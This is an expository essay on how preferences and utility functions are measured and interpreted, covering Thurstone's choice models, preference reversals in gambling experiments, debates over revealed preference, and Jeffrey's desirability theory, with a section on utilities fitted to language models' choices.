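Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Suppose the doctor chooses Boston over Los Angeles 73 per cent of the time and San Francisco over Boston 88 per cent of the time. San Francisco then scores 3 points higher than Los Angeles, so she should choose it over Los Angeles about 95 per cent of the time. Thurstone's simplest version predicts 96 per cent, and telling the two models apart would take a great many answers.

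The prediction can fail. If the analyst asked each question 100 times and the doctor chose San Francisco over Los Angeles 90 times, chance could easily explain the shortfall, because the two shares behind the prediction are also uncertain. But if the analyst asked often enough to be sure that the true share was 80 per cent, changing the shape of the curve could not explain the result. If the noise is independent and equal for every city, San Francisco must beat Los Angeles at least as often as it beats Boston, which is 88 per cent of the time, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

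Thurstone's full law could still fit a share of 80 per cent if, for example, the doctor's opinion of Los Angeles varied about seven times as much as her opinions of the other two cities. But it still requires at least 73 per cent, the lower of the first two shares. If she chose San Francisco over Los Angeles only half the time, we could not explain her choices with a single scale. She might be judging by climate on some days and by closeness to her family on others.

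Five cities form ten pairs but have only four gaps to estimate, so an analyst has six such checks. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a statistical test of whether a whole set of comparisons fits a model of this kind.

### Does choosing more often mean preferring more strongly?

Thurstone reasoned that if 90 per cent of judges think crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent think B is worse than C, then A and B are much further apart than B and C. The same reasoning would let us estimate the doctor's strength of preference without asking her to compare improvements.

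The objection to measuring strength of preference by choice frequency is that people always choose a tiny advantage if it is obvious. Suppose a doctor has two job offers in San Francisco that are identical except that one pays $10 a year more. She takes the extra $10 every time, but she chooses San Francisco over Los Angeles only 95 per cent of the time. If frequency measured strength, $10 a year would matter more to her than the difference between the two cities.

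Thurstone's law can account for this because the noise differs between the two cases. Whatever makes San Francisco seem better or worse on a given day affects both San Francisco offers equally, so their correlation is close to 1. Suppose each offer's value varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the extra $10 is worth 0.1. If the variations were independent, she would choose the better-paid job 53 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.999, she would choose it 99 per cent of the time. Bradley and Terry's formula does not include correlation, and it can fail in practice when options are similar. It belongs to a family of models in which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the axiom fails for similar chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a website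 where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

When some judgements are noisier than others, how often people prefer one option to another also stops being a reliable measure of how strongly they prefer it. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three samples of work, A, B and C, where judgements of B vary 1.5 times as much as judgements of A, and judgements of C vary 1.5 times as much as judgements of B. People could then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 per cent of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

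These replies save the theory but weaken the method because, as Thurstone pointed out, if every pair can have its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than equations, so the choices cannot determine the gaps in value. To infer strength of preference from choice frequencies, an analyst has to assume something about the noise. Roughly equal and independent noise is a more plausible assumption for five different cities than for two nearly identical jobs.

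*Time will tell* (2018) describes how response times can also help recover preferences from noisy choices. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. Suppose the doctor picks Boston over Los Angeles 80 per cent of the time, always after long hesitation, and picks Los Angeles instantly the rest of the time. Boston may usually seem slightly better to her and Los Angeles occasionally far better, so her average value for Los Angeles could be higher. Her choices alone would not reveal this. But response times do not resolve the objection about the extra $10, because she would take that instantly too.

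### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

All these methods assume that there is a stable value for the noise to vary around. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested that assumption by asking people about the same bets in two ways. One pair of bets was:

- a safer bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
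- a riskier bet, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the safer bet pays $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs like this one. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

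In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet. In a third, the researchers paid 14 students their winnings, asked every question three times and reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. The table shows each kind of reversal as a share of all the pairs people judged.

| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
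|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Indifference does not explain the reversals. In the first experiment the students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". The average was 2.94, and it was as high when they reversed as when they were consistent. The split in a group's choices is also a poor guide to how strong its members' preferences are. The students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time overall, but 65 per cent of them never called a preference slight.

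*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott still found preference reversals, which were stronger when people had money at stake. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

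### One preference with errors, or several made to order

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people process the bets differently in the two tasks. To set a price, someone starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. She hardly needs to adjust from $4, but she needs to adjust a lot from $16. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, and the chances of winning and the possible losses matter more. In the first experiment, students priced the riskier bets on average $3.56 above what they were worth, and the safer bets 7 cents below.

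Many psychologists have since concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have. On this view, asking the doctor the same question more often gives a better estimate of how she answers that question, but a different question might produce a different function. For example, asking her to choose between job offers could produce a different scale for the cities than asking what salary would make up for living in each one.

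The rival view is that people have one underlying preference and make errors in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version in which each person truly prefers one of the two bets but sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, we can calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurs. This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The model comes closest to the data at p = ½, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

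A more flexible error model, which lets pricing errors differ between bets, explains preference reversals better. Hardly anyone would ask much more than $3.95 for a bet that pays at most $4, but people can easily ask far too much for a bet that might pay $16. Someone who values the two bets equally and prices them carelessly will therefore tend to overprice the riskier one. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining randomness in people's choices with an effect of how the question is asked. Experience can also make reversals less systematic. *The preference reversal phenomenon*, by Cox and Grether, reports reversals in the first round of an auction, but in some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals in the two directions became about equally common, as they would if the remaining ones were ordinary mistakes.

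The two views are closer than they appear. An error that raises prices by $3.56 on average, and only for one kind of bet, is systematic, so repeating the question won't average it out. A theorist who defends a single underlying preference therefore has to say which task distorts it. Choice is a natural candidate for the undistorted task, but that needs an argument, because people attend to different things in the two tasks and neither is obviously the right way to judge a bet.

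Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and pointed out their inconsistencies. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing that a series of trades, like the one in the usual defence of transitivity, would keep costing them money. The last two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt. Another student explained that choosing and pricing were "two different models". An analyst can help most people reach consistent answers, but the interview may influence what those answers are.

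### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have fitted the same kind of scale to the choices of AI language models, which they can question thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate average and standard deviation for each outcome. Larger models' choices fitted the scale better, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. From the fitted utilities, they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such figures depend heavily on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or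 a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But for a given pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of their utilities across the five settings was typically about two and a half times the smallest, counting "no change" as zero.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that seven models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise around one ordering could explain. A mixture of several orderings often predicted their choices better. The test assumes equal noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues did not assume this, and a single scale with unequal noise might explain some of the violations. Such a scale could not explain the cycles, as when one model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive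 rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people, so they need not come from conflicting values. Even a scale that fits well may predict little beyond the choices themselves. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 77 per cent of the time.

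## What a utility function describes: choices, judgements or neither

The utilities fitted to language models predicted the models' choices well, but not how well the models would work towards an outcome. This result counts against the fitted utilities if a utility function describes what an agent wants, but not if it describes only what the agent chooses. Economists have argued over these two interpretations since the late nineteenth century, nearly always as applied to people.

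Suppose the doctor's function gives Boston a higher number than Los Angeles. Behaviourists take this to mean that she picks Boston when she can have either city. Mentalists take it to mean that she judges Boston better and that this judgement helps cause her choice. Some philosophers reject both readings.

### Choices and nothing else

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to explain what consumers buy while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as Guala (2019) recounts in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. His only rule was that if someone takes one batch of goods when she could have had another, she does not take the other when she could have had the first. Suppose bread costs $2 and wine $10, and she spends $50 on ten loaves and three bottles. Five loaves and four bottles would also have cost $50. If bread then falls to $1 and she spends $45 on five loaves and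 four bottles, she breaks the rule, because her old basket would now have cost only $40. We can check whether she follows the rule without asking what she thinks of bread or wine. Samuelson later called the approach "revealed preference".

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in 2008, in a paper called "The case for mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

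- Only choices count as evidence for an economic theory.
- Two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

If the second claim is right, there is nothing to settle about whether Boston is worth 0.60 or 0.75 to the doctor, at least between the two explanations that share the same u.

Dietrich and List reply that the evidence available to any science grows as its methods improve, so economists have no reason to restrict theirs to choices for ever. They also distinguish what a theory is about from the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, study pots and pans to learn how people lived, so their theories are about more than pots. Likewise, an economist who uses only choices as evidence could still think, as the word "revealed" in "revealed preference" suggests, that they are evidence of something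 else, such as what people judge better.

### Mistakes about what is on offer

Hausman argues against behaviourism on the grounds that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala illustrates the point with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed, so he eats at Bella Napoli. Vincent eats there because he prefers it. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so a preference cannot simply be a choice. We could work out what each man prefers if we knew what he believed, but to infer his beliefs from his choices, we would already need to know his preferences.

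Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that we need some facts about the agent's mind to say which options she is choosing between, but maintains that preferences can still be patterns of choice. Tony thought Vesuvio was not an option, so on this account he did not choose Bella Napoli over it. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, so we cannot tell what people have chosen by watching them. He adds that working out people's beliefs requires relying on preferences in the mental sense, but acknowledges that Thoma could reply that economists can leave that job to others.

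Games raise a different problem for the view that preferences are only choices. Suppose the doctor can either accept Boston or enter a national scheme whose director will send her to San Francisco or Chicago. Her decision depends on which city she thinks the director would pick and how much she would like it, so a game theorist needs her utilities for both cities. But in this game, only the director chooses between San Francisco and Chicago. If preferences were only choices, the doctor would have no preference between those outcomes, and the theorist could not write down the game. Similarly, people's preferences about who wins an election help explain how they vote, although no single voter chooses the winner.

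Thoma's definition of preference also covers what someone would choose if she had the chance. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction of a choice rather than an actual one. To predict that the doctor would take San Francisco, we have to assume that she is now disposed to take it if she believes both cities are available, and this disposition is what he means by a mental preference.

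Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sees a further difficulty with hypothetical choices. To find out how the doctor ranks Chicago and Ann Arbor, her two least favourite cities, we would have to imagine that she had only those two offers. She would then believe that the other three cities were unavailable, which could change her other beliefs. She might suspect that her reputation had suffered, and pick Ann Arbor because a friend there could help repair it. As with the lottery that offered peace in Syria, her choice might not show how she ranks the options now. Elliott accepts that removing a few options may make little difference. But a full utility function requires comparing a great many options, and most of these comparisons involve removing nearly all the others.

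Thoma points out that the behavioural reading lets economists who work with data ignore the psychology behind people's choices and infer future choices more directly from past ones. Hausman replies that his own account also leaves out most of the psychology, and that past choices are often a poor guide by themselves. How someone voted last time helps us predict her vote between two new candidates only if we can infer from it what she thinks of their policies and personalities. Thoma's case is stronger when people choose repeatedly among the same things, as in weekly shopping. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, rejects three strategies for rescuing revealed preference.

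### Judgements that help to cause choices

Hausman bases his own view on how economists use the word "preference". His argument has three steps:

1. Economists assume that people's preferences, beliefs and constraints together determine what they choose.
2. If preferences left out anything else that influences choice, such as a moral commitment, they could not play this part.
3. Preferences must therefore take in everything the agent considers relevant, which makes them total evaluations.

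In everyday speech, someone might say that she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to go out. In Hausman's sense of "prefer", she prefers going if she goes because of the promise. He regards this as a modelling choice, which is sensible for predicting what people do but poor for understanding how they deliberate.

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are as real as electrons, which nobody can observe directly either. Their premises are:

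1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories require is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

They conclude that we should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real mental states. They count something as required by a theory only if all the theory's acceptable interpretations share it. This limits the conclusion just as a uniqueness theorem limits the meaning of the numbers. We can choose the zero and the unit of the doctor's u freely, so the argument gives us no reason to think that either corresponds to anything in her mind.

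The exception in the second premise also matters because some people choose as in Allais's case, or choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, which gives us reason to doubt that they maximise expected utility. But the theories that try to do better, such as Buchak's, also contain preferences and beliefs. The argument may therefore support the reality of preferences without supporting the particular function that expected-utility theory assigns.

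The dispute has practical consequences when several explanations fit the same choices. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake might want the second-largest, be following a rule of politeness, or hope for her host's approval. Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which explanation is right, and that we can look for it by asking her or by seeing what she does in new situations. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that explanations do not differ at all if they predict all the same choices.

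### "Because it had more utility"

If utility only summarises the doctor's choices, saying that she chose Boston over Los Angeles because it had more utility just means that she chose Boston because Boston is what she chooses. Guala compares explanations of this kind to Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

If utility represents her judgements, the same sentence is shorthand for saying that she accepted Boston because she judged it better and believed that she could have either city. This causal explanation could be false, since she might have ticked the wrong box or believed that Los Angeles had withdrawn its offer. Hausman stresses that utility is not a special good that people pursue. The doctor may want to live near her family, but she does not also want Boston to have a high utility number.

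In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers the charge of emptiness by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On a unificationist view, a theory explains facts by bringing many of them under one pattern. A function that an analyst derives from some of the doctor's choices may correctly predict others, so saying that her choice of Boston fits the same pattern can be informative. But the pattern only helps us predict her choices and doesn't show what led her to choose Boston.

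### Neither choices nor judgements

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues that preferences in economics do not need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. We can use the axioms of geometry to reason about points without defining a point, and the conditions on preferences might work in the same way. Angner also objects that Hausman's account makes preferences the result of exhaustive weighing, which economists do not model and cognitive science has largely refuted.

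Hausman replies that he never thought people could weigh up everything. Complete and transitive rankings are an idealisation, and by calling preferences evaluations he means only that they are rankings that influence choices, even if they rest on a whim. He concedes that some of his earlier wording invited Angner's interpretation. He still thinks defining preference is useful, because it reminds economists to explain how preferences between acts depend on preferences between their consequences. Without that explanation, their theory is only that people choose whatever they most prefer.

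Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing the chemistry, and that someone with certain beliefs will tend to choose one thing over another without knowing what goes on inside her. Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. After a pepperoni pizza makes Tony ill, he refuses the next one because of a gut feeling, another because he remembers being ill, and a third out of habit, but his preference is the same each time.

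The mechanism need not be psychological. Suppose a buyer comparing three cars, X, Y and Z, saves effort by preferring whichever of two cars is better on more attributes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

A buyer who compares cars two at a time, and prefers whichever is better on most of three attributes, can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A three-member hiring committee that votes on two candidates at a time can form the same cycle, even though each member's ranking is transitive. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but helping the committee would require changing its voting rules. Researchers also attribute preferences to animals. For example, hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

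Hausman accepts this criticism. His account covers only human preferences, so it is less general than one that also covers committees, animals and robots. Part of the disagreement is about the word "mental", because Dietrich and List treat anything that plays the role of a preference as a likely mental state. But Guala's examples still matter for representing value judgements, because if a utility function can fit a crab's movements, a good fit is not enough to show that anyone has judged anything to be good. The doctor's own statement that she has made such a judgement is better evidence.

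### The same behaviour from opposite values

We cannot work out what someone values from their behaviour alone, even if we observe all of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this while discussing machines that would learn people's goals by watching them. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes.

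Let R be the doctor's scores for the five cities, and suppose her planner always picks the city with the highest reward. Offered Boston and Los Angeles, she takes Boston, because 60 is more than 40. Now suppose instead that her reward function is −R, so she values the cities in the opposite order, and that her planner always picks the city with the lowest reward. She again takes Boston, because −60 is less than −40. Both explanations predict the same choice from any set of cities we could offer her. But to do her a favour, we would send her to San Francisco under the first explanation and to Ann Arbor under the second.

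More generally, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour we observed. Watching her in more situations does not help, because the planner can cover those too. Talking to her does not help either if we count speech as behaviour, because someone who always does what she thinks worst might also always say the opposite of what she thinks.

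A behaviourist can answer that maximising R and minimising −R are two descriptions of the same thing, so there is nothing to find out. The behaviourist must then deny that a doctor who loves San Francisco differs in any way from one who hates it but always acts against her own values.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The program for −R and a minimiser is barely longer than the one for R and a maximiser, since it only reverses two signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the realistic one, such as that the doctor values nothing and has a planner that produces her behaviour anyway. The realistic explanation is longer because it has to separate her values from her mistakes. These results assume a reasonable programming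 language, since we could invent one in which the realistic explanation was a single symbol.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and that we cannot derive these from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we already share many such assumptions.

### What the theorems leave open

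Savage's theorem derives a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit, but only on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility and her utilities do not vary with the state. Under other decision rules, the same choices are compatible with different beliefs. Suppose the doctor believes to degree ¼ that the funding agency will renew her grant and to degree ¼ that it will refuse, and weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. She then makes the same choices as someone who gives each event a probability of ½ and maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed examples of this kind in 2000. We could plausibly say that the two have the same beliefs on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but that reply does not work for R and −R.

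Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining a person's beliefs and desires as the ones that make her an expected-utility maximiser, a view that Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg call characterisational representationalism. Elliott sets out an argument from the philosopher David Lewis that choices leave beliefs and desires open even for someone who maximises expected utility. For example, the doctor might care what will become of her department in Boston a century after her death, but no evidence she will ever get bears on this. The table applies Elliott's numbers to two possible doctors who both move to Boston.

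| The department in a century | Probability (A) | Value (A) | Probability (B) | Value (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | ½ | 9 | ⅙ | 3 |
| Unchanged | ⅓ | 6 | ⅓ | 6 |
| Closed | ⅙ | 3 | ½ | 9 |

Doctor A hopes that the department will thrive, Doctor B hopes that it will close, and each thinks the outcome they hope for is the most likely of the three. Moving to Boston has an average value of 7 for both, so if they agree about everything else, they will always make the same choices.

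Lewis's solution was to favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the doctor's life. Unless she had a grudge against the department, we would conclude that she was like A. Armstrong and Mindermann say we need assumptions of this kind. Elliott thinks that theorems like Savage's may show how preferences relate to beliefs and desires, but not how to find any of these from choices alone.

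### Preference as a judgement of expected goodness

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, asks which ordinary mental states would meet the conditions of expected-utility theory in a rational person. Liking is one candidate, but a person's likes and dislikes may not yet form a consistent ranking. She can reasonably like the idea of reading a long book because it will teach her a lot, and also dislike the idea because the style is tedious.

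A utility function could also be taken to describe choices. Suppose someone is torn between a career in the army and one in the church, and would accept either. If we add an army post that pays $500 more, she rules out the original army post but not the church. Judged by her choices, she now prefers the church to the original army post, which she didn't before. No fixed utilities for the two careers can fit her choices in both situations.

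The last candidate is judging one thing better than another, but this needs refining. Suppose the doctor is 51 per cent confident that Boston is better than Los Angeles by 1 point, and 49 per cent confident that Los Angeles is better by 20. She thinks Boston is probably better, but she should choose Los Angeles, which is about 9 points better on average. Wedgwood therefore proposes that rational choices depend on expected goodness, the average of how good an option would be on each possibility, weighted by the agent's confidence in it. Comparisons of these averages automatically satisfy transitivity and independence. But if preferences are judgements of expected goodness, he argues, a theory of rational choice can use goodness directly and no longer needs utility.

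One reply starts from Wedgwood's own concession that, if we define goodness before we have a theory of rational choice, it seems rational to be averse to risk about it. For example, someone might take 100 units of good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble averages 100.5. Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximise the expectation of a special kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness. But we need a way to measure choiceworthiness. The doctor's direct judgements put Boston at 0.60, and plain averages of those scores do not match her choices between gambles. If she is rational in Wedgwood's sense, the analyst can get numbers whose averages do match by asking her about gambles, which is how we found Boston's utility of 0.75. So we would still be using utility to measure what guides the doctor's choices, even if utility itself does not guide them.

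Choiceworthiness also varies with the options available, as it must in the example of the two careers. Wedgwood can accept this because he does not want to keep utility, but then his judgements do not give each option a fixed number either. His argument about liking is harder to answer. If the doctor likes San Francisco for its climate and dislikes it for its distance from her family, she has to weigh these against each other before she has a ranking that a function can represent.

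## Judging propositions: desirable, better and good

Neither u nor v has a fixed zero, so we can't use either to determine whether the doctor thinks any of the five cities is good. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory provides a zero because it assigns values to propositions, and a proposition, unlike a city, has a negation to compare it with.

### Averaging over the ways a proposition could be true

We have already valued "I will live in California" by averaging over San Francisco and Los Angeles. In general, suppose that p₁, p₂ and so on are all the different ways p could be true, and that no two of them can be true together. Then

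Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …,

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability the agent gives to p₁ on the supposition that p is true.

Savage kept acts, states and outcomes apart, but Jeffrey treats them all as propositions. One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how much someone values the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and that how much she values a swim with cramp depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out a version of Jeffrey's theory in which every proposition divides further in this way, so no value is independent of belief.

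### Zero as no news

"The agency will renew the grant or it will not" is a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens. Its value is the average value of everything the doctor thinks might happen, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Savage suggested to Jeffrey that Des measures news value, or how much someone would welcome learning that a proposition is true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) explains that it is natural to give a tautology the value 0 because it is no news. A proposition is then good if its value is above 0. Because the tautology's value lies between the values of p and not-p, p is good exactly when it is better than its negation.

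Suppose that, on a scale with a provisional zero, every way the agency might renew the doctor's grant is worth 8 to her and every way it might refuse is worth −2. If she gives renewal a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0, and renewal is 8 above it. If she gives renewal a probability of 0.9, the average is 7, and renewal is only 1 above it. The last two columns of the table show the values with the zero moved to the average.

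| Probability of renewal | Average on the provisional scale | Des(renewal) | Des(refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 0.1 | −9.9 |

Desirability therefore depends on belief, even when the agent's opinion of each possibility stays the same. With the tautology at 0, the general rule is

Des(p) = (1 − P(p)) × (Des(p) − Des(not-p)),

so as the doctor becomes certain of renewal, its desirability shrinks to nothing. Jeffrey accepted this consequence and held that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true. Socrates makes a similar claim in Plato's *Symposium*. The philosopher David Lewis assumed instead that learning p leaves its desirability unchanged, in an argument that the next section examines.

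A doctor who is sure of her grant still thinks it matters. The difference between renewal and refusal is 10 in every row, so an analyst who wants to record how much the grant matters to her should report that difference. Des instead measures how pleased she would be to hear the news.

Even whether a city counts as good depends on what the doctor expects. If she thinks all five cities are equally likely, her scores average 43, and Boston, at 60, is good news. If she gives San Francisco a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1, the average is 71.5 and Boston is bad news, although she likes it as much as before. If she disliked all five cities but was sure she would live in one of them, San Francisco would still count as good. "Good" in Jeffrey's theory means better than expected, which is weaker than what most people mean by the word.

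Good news also need not be worth bringing about. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each act nicely or nastily, and care only about your own rewards. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Because you think alike, you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do whatever you do. The news that you will be nice is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the news that you will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But you cannot influence your twin, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does, so most people conclude that you should be nasty. Broome thinks this may be an objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of value, since it would still be better for you if you turned out to be nice.

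### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences between propositions yield both Des and P if they meet certain conditions. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must also satisfy:

- Averaging: if p and q cannot both be true and p is better than q, then "p or q" is worse than p and better than q. If p and q are equally good, "p or q" is exactly as good as each of them.
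- Impartiality: suppose p and q are equally good and cannot both be true. Take a proposition r that is incompatible with both and is not equally good. If "p or r" is exactly as good as "q or r", the same holds for every other such r.

The domain must also contain the negation of each proposition and the disjunction ("or") of any collection of them. Each proposition must divide into more specific ones, for example according to how a coin would land. The domain excludes any proposition the agent thinks impossible.

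Averaging is plausible because a proposition can hardly be better, or worse, than every way it could be true. It is weaker than independence and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not directly rule out the common choices in Allais's case. It also helps with a puzzle about the word "or" from Hansson's *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001). You would rather receive 100 tomorrow than 50. But receiving 100 is logically equivalent to "receiving 100 and being robbed of everything the day after, or receiving 100 and not being robbed", which doesn't sound better than receiving 50 because the wording suggests that each possibility must be better than 50. Under averaging, the unlikely robbery lowers the value only a little.

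Impartiality is harder to defend. If r is better than p and q, then "p or r" is more valuable the less likely p is, because more of the weight falls on r. So if "p or r" and "q or r" are equally good, p and q must be equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every r. But this explanation assumes that the agent weights values by probabilities, which the theorem is supposed to prove. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome replies that Savage's condition about staking prizes on events has the same weakness.

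### Preferences that fit more than one set of beliefs

Bolker's theorem fixes the numbers less tightly than Savage's does. If P and Des fit someone's preferences, with the tautology at 0, then so do

P′(p) = P(p) × (1 + c × Des(p)) and

Des′(p) = a × Des(p) / (1 + c × Des(p)),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + c × Des(p) above 0 for every proposition. When c is 0, only the unit changes. Other values of c change her probabilities too. In the table, the agency can refuse the doctor's grant in two ways, and the last two columns come from setting c at 0.25 and a at 1.5.

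| The agency's decision | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renews | 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Refuses but lets her reapply | 0.4 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 |
| Refuses for good | 0.4 | −3 | 0.1 | −18 |

With P and Des, the doctor expects a refusal and would be delighted by a renewal, while with P′ and Des′, she expects a renewal and dreads a permanent refusal. Yet both pairs of functions rank the three decisions, and all their combinations, in the same order. For example, "the agency will not refuse for good" is worth 2 on both.

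These transformations never change the sign of a proposition's value, so preferences alone can determine whether p is good in Jeffrey's sense. Preferences cannot always determine which of two improvements is bigger. Under Des, going from permanent refusal to a chance to reapply gains 2 points, and going from there to renewal gains 9. Under Des′, the gains are 16 and 6. Jeffrey's theory therefore provides the zero that u and v lack, but it does not always determine which improvement is bigger, as they do.

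A gamble with known chances would distinguish the two descriptions. An even chance of renewal or permanent refusal is worth 2.5 under Des, which is better than a chance to reapply, but −7 under Des′, which is worse. Jeffrey did without such gambles because many of them, like some of Savage's acts, are impossible. Nobody can, for example, make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent keeps her actual beliefs about how the world works. Uniqueness also returns without gambles if the agent's preferences are unbounded (Des has neither an upper nor a lower limit), because c must then be 0.

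The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that weak uniqueness may be a main reason why economists, who have usually wanted to infer beliefs from preferences alone, have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce sees no problem, because he does not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine beliefs. He points out that adding conditions on which propositions the agent thinks more likely can give a unique result. Richard Bradley gets one by adding propositions of the form "if p, then q".

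### Defining "good" by "better"

Long before Jeffrey, the philosopher Albert Brogan defined "good" as better than its negation in *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919). On his view, a thing is good if its existence is better than its non-existence, and bad if the reverse holds. He argued that "better" is the basic value word and that we can define the others from it. "Good" alone is not enough, because something that is not good may be indifferent rather than bad. Adding "bad" is still not enough, because we could not say which of two good things is better, and saying that one has "more goodness" only uses "better" under another name.

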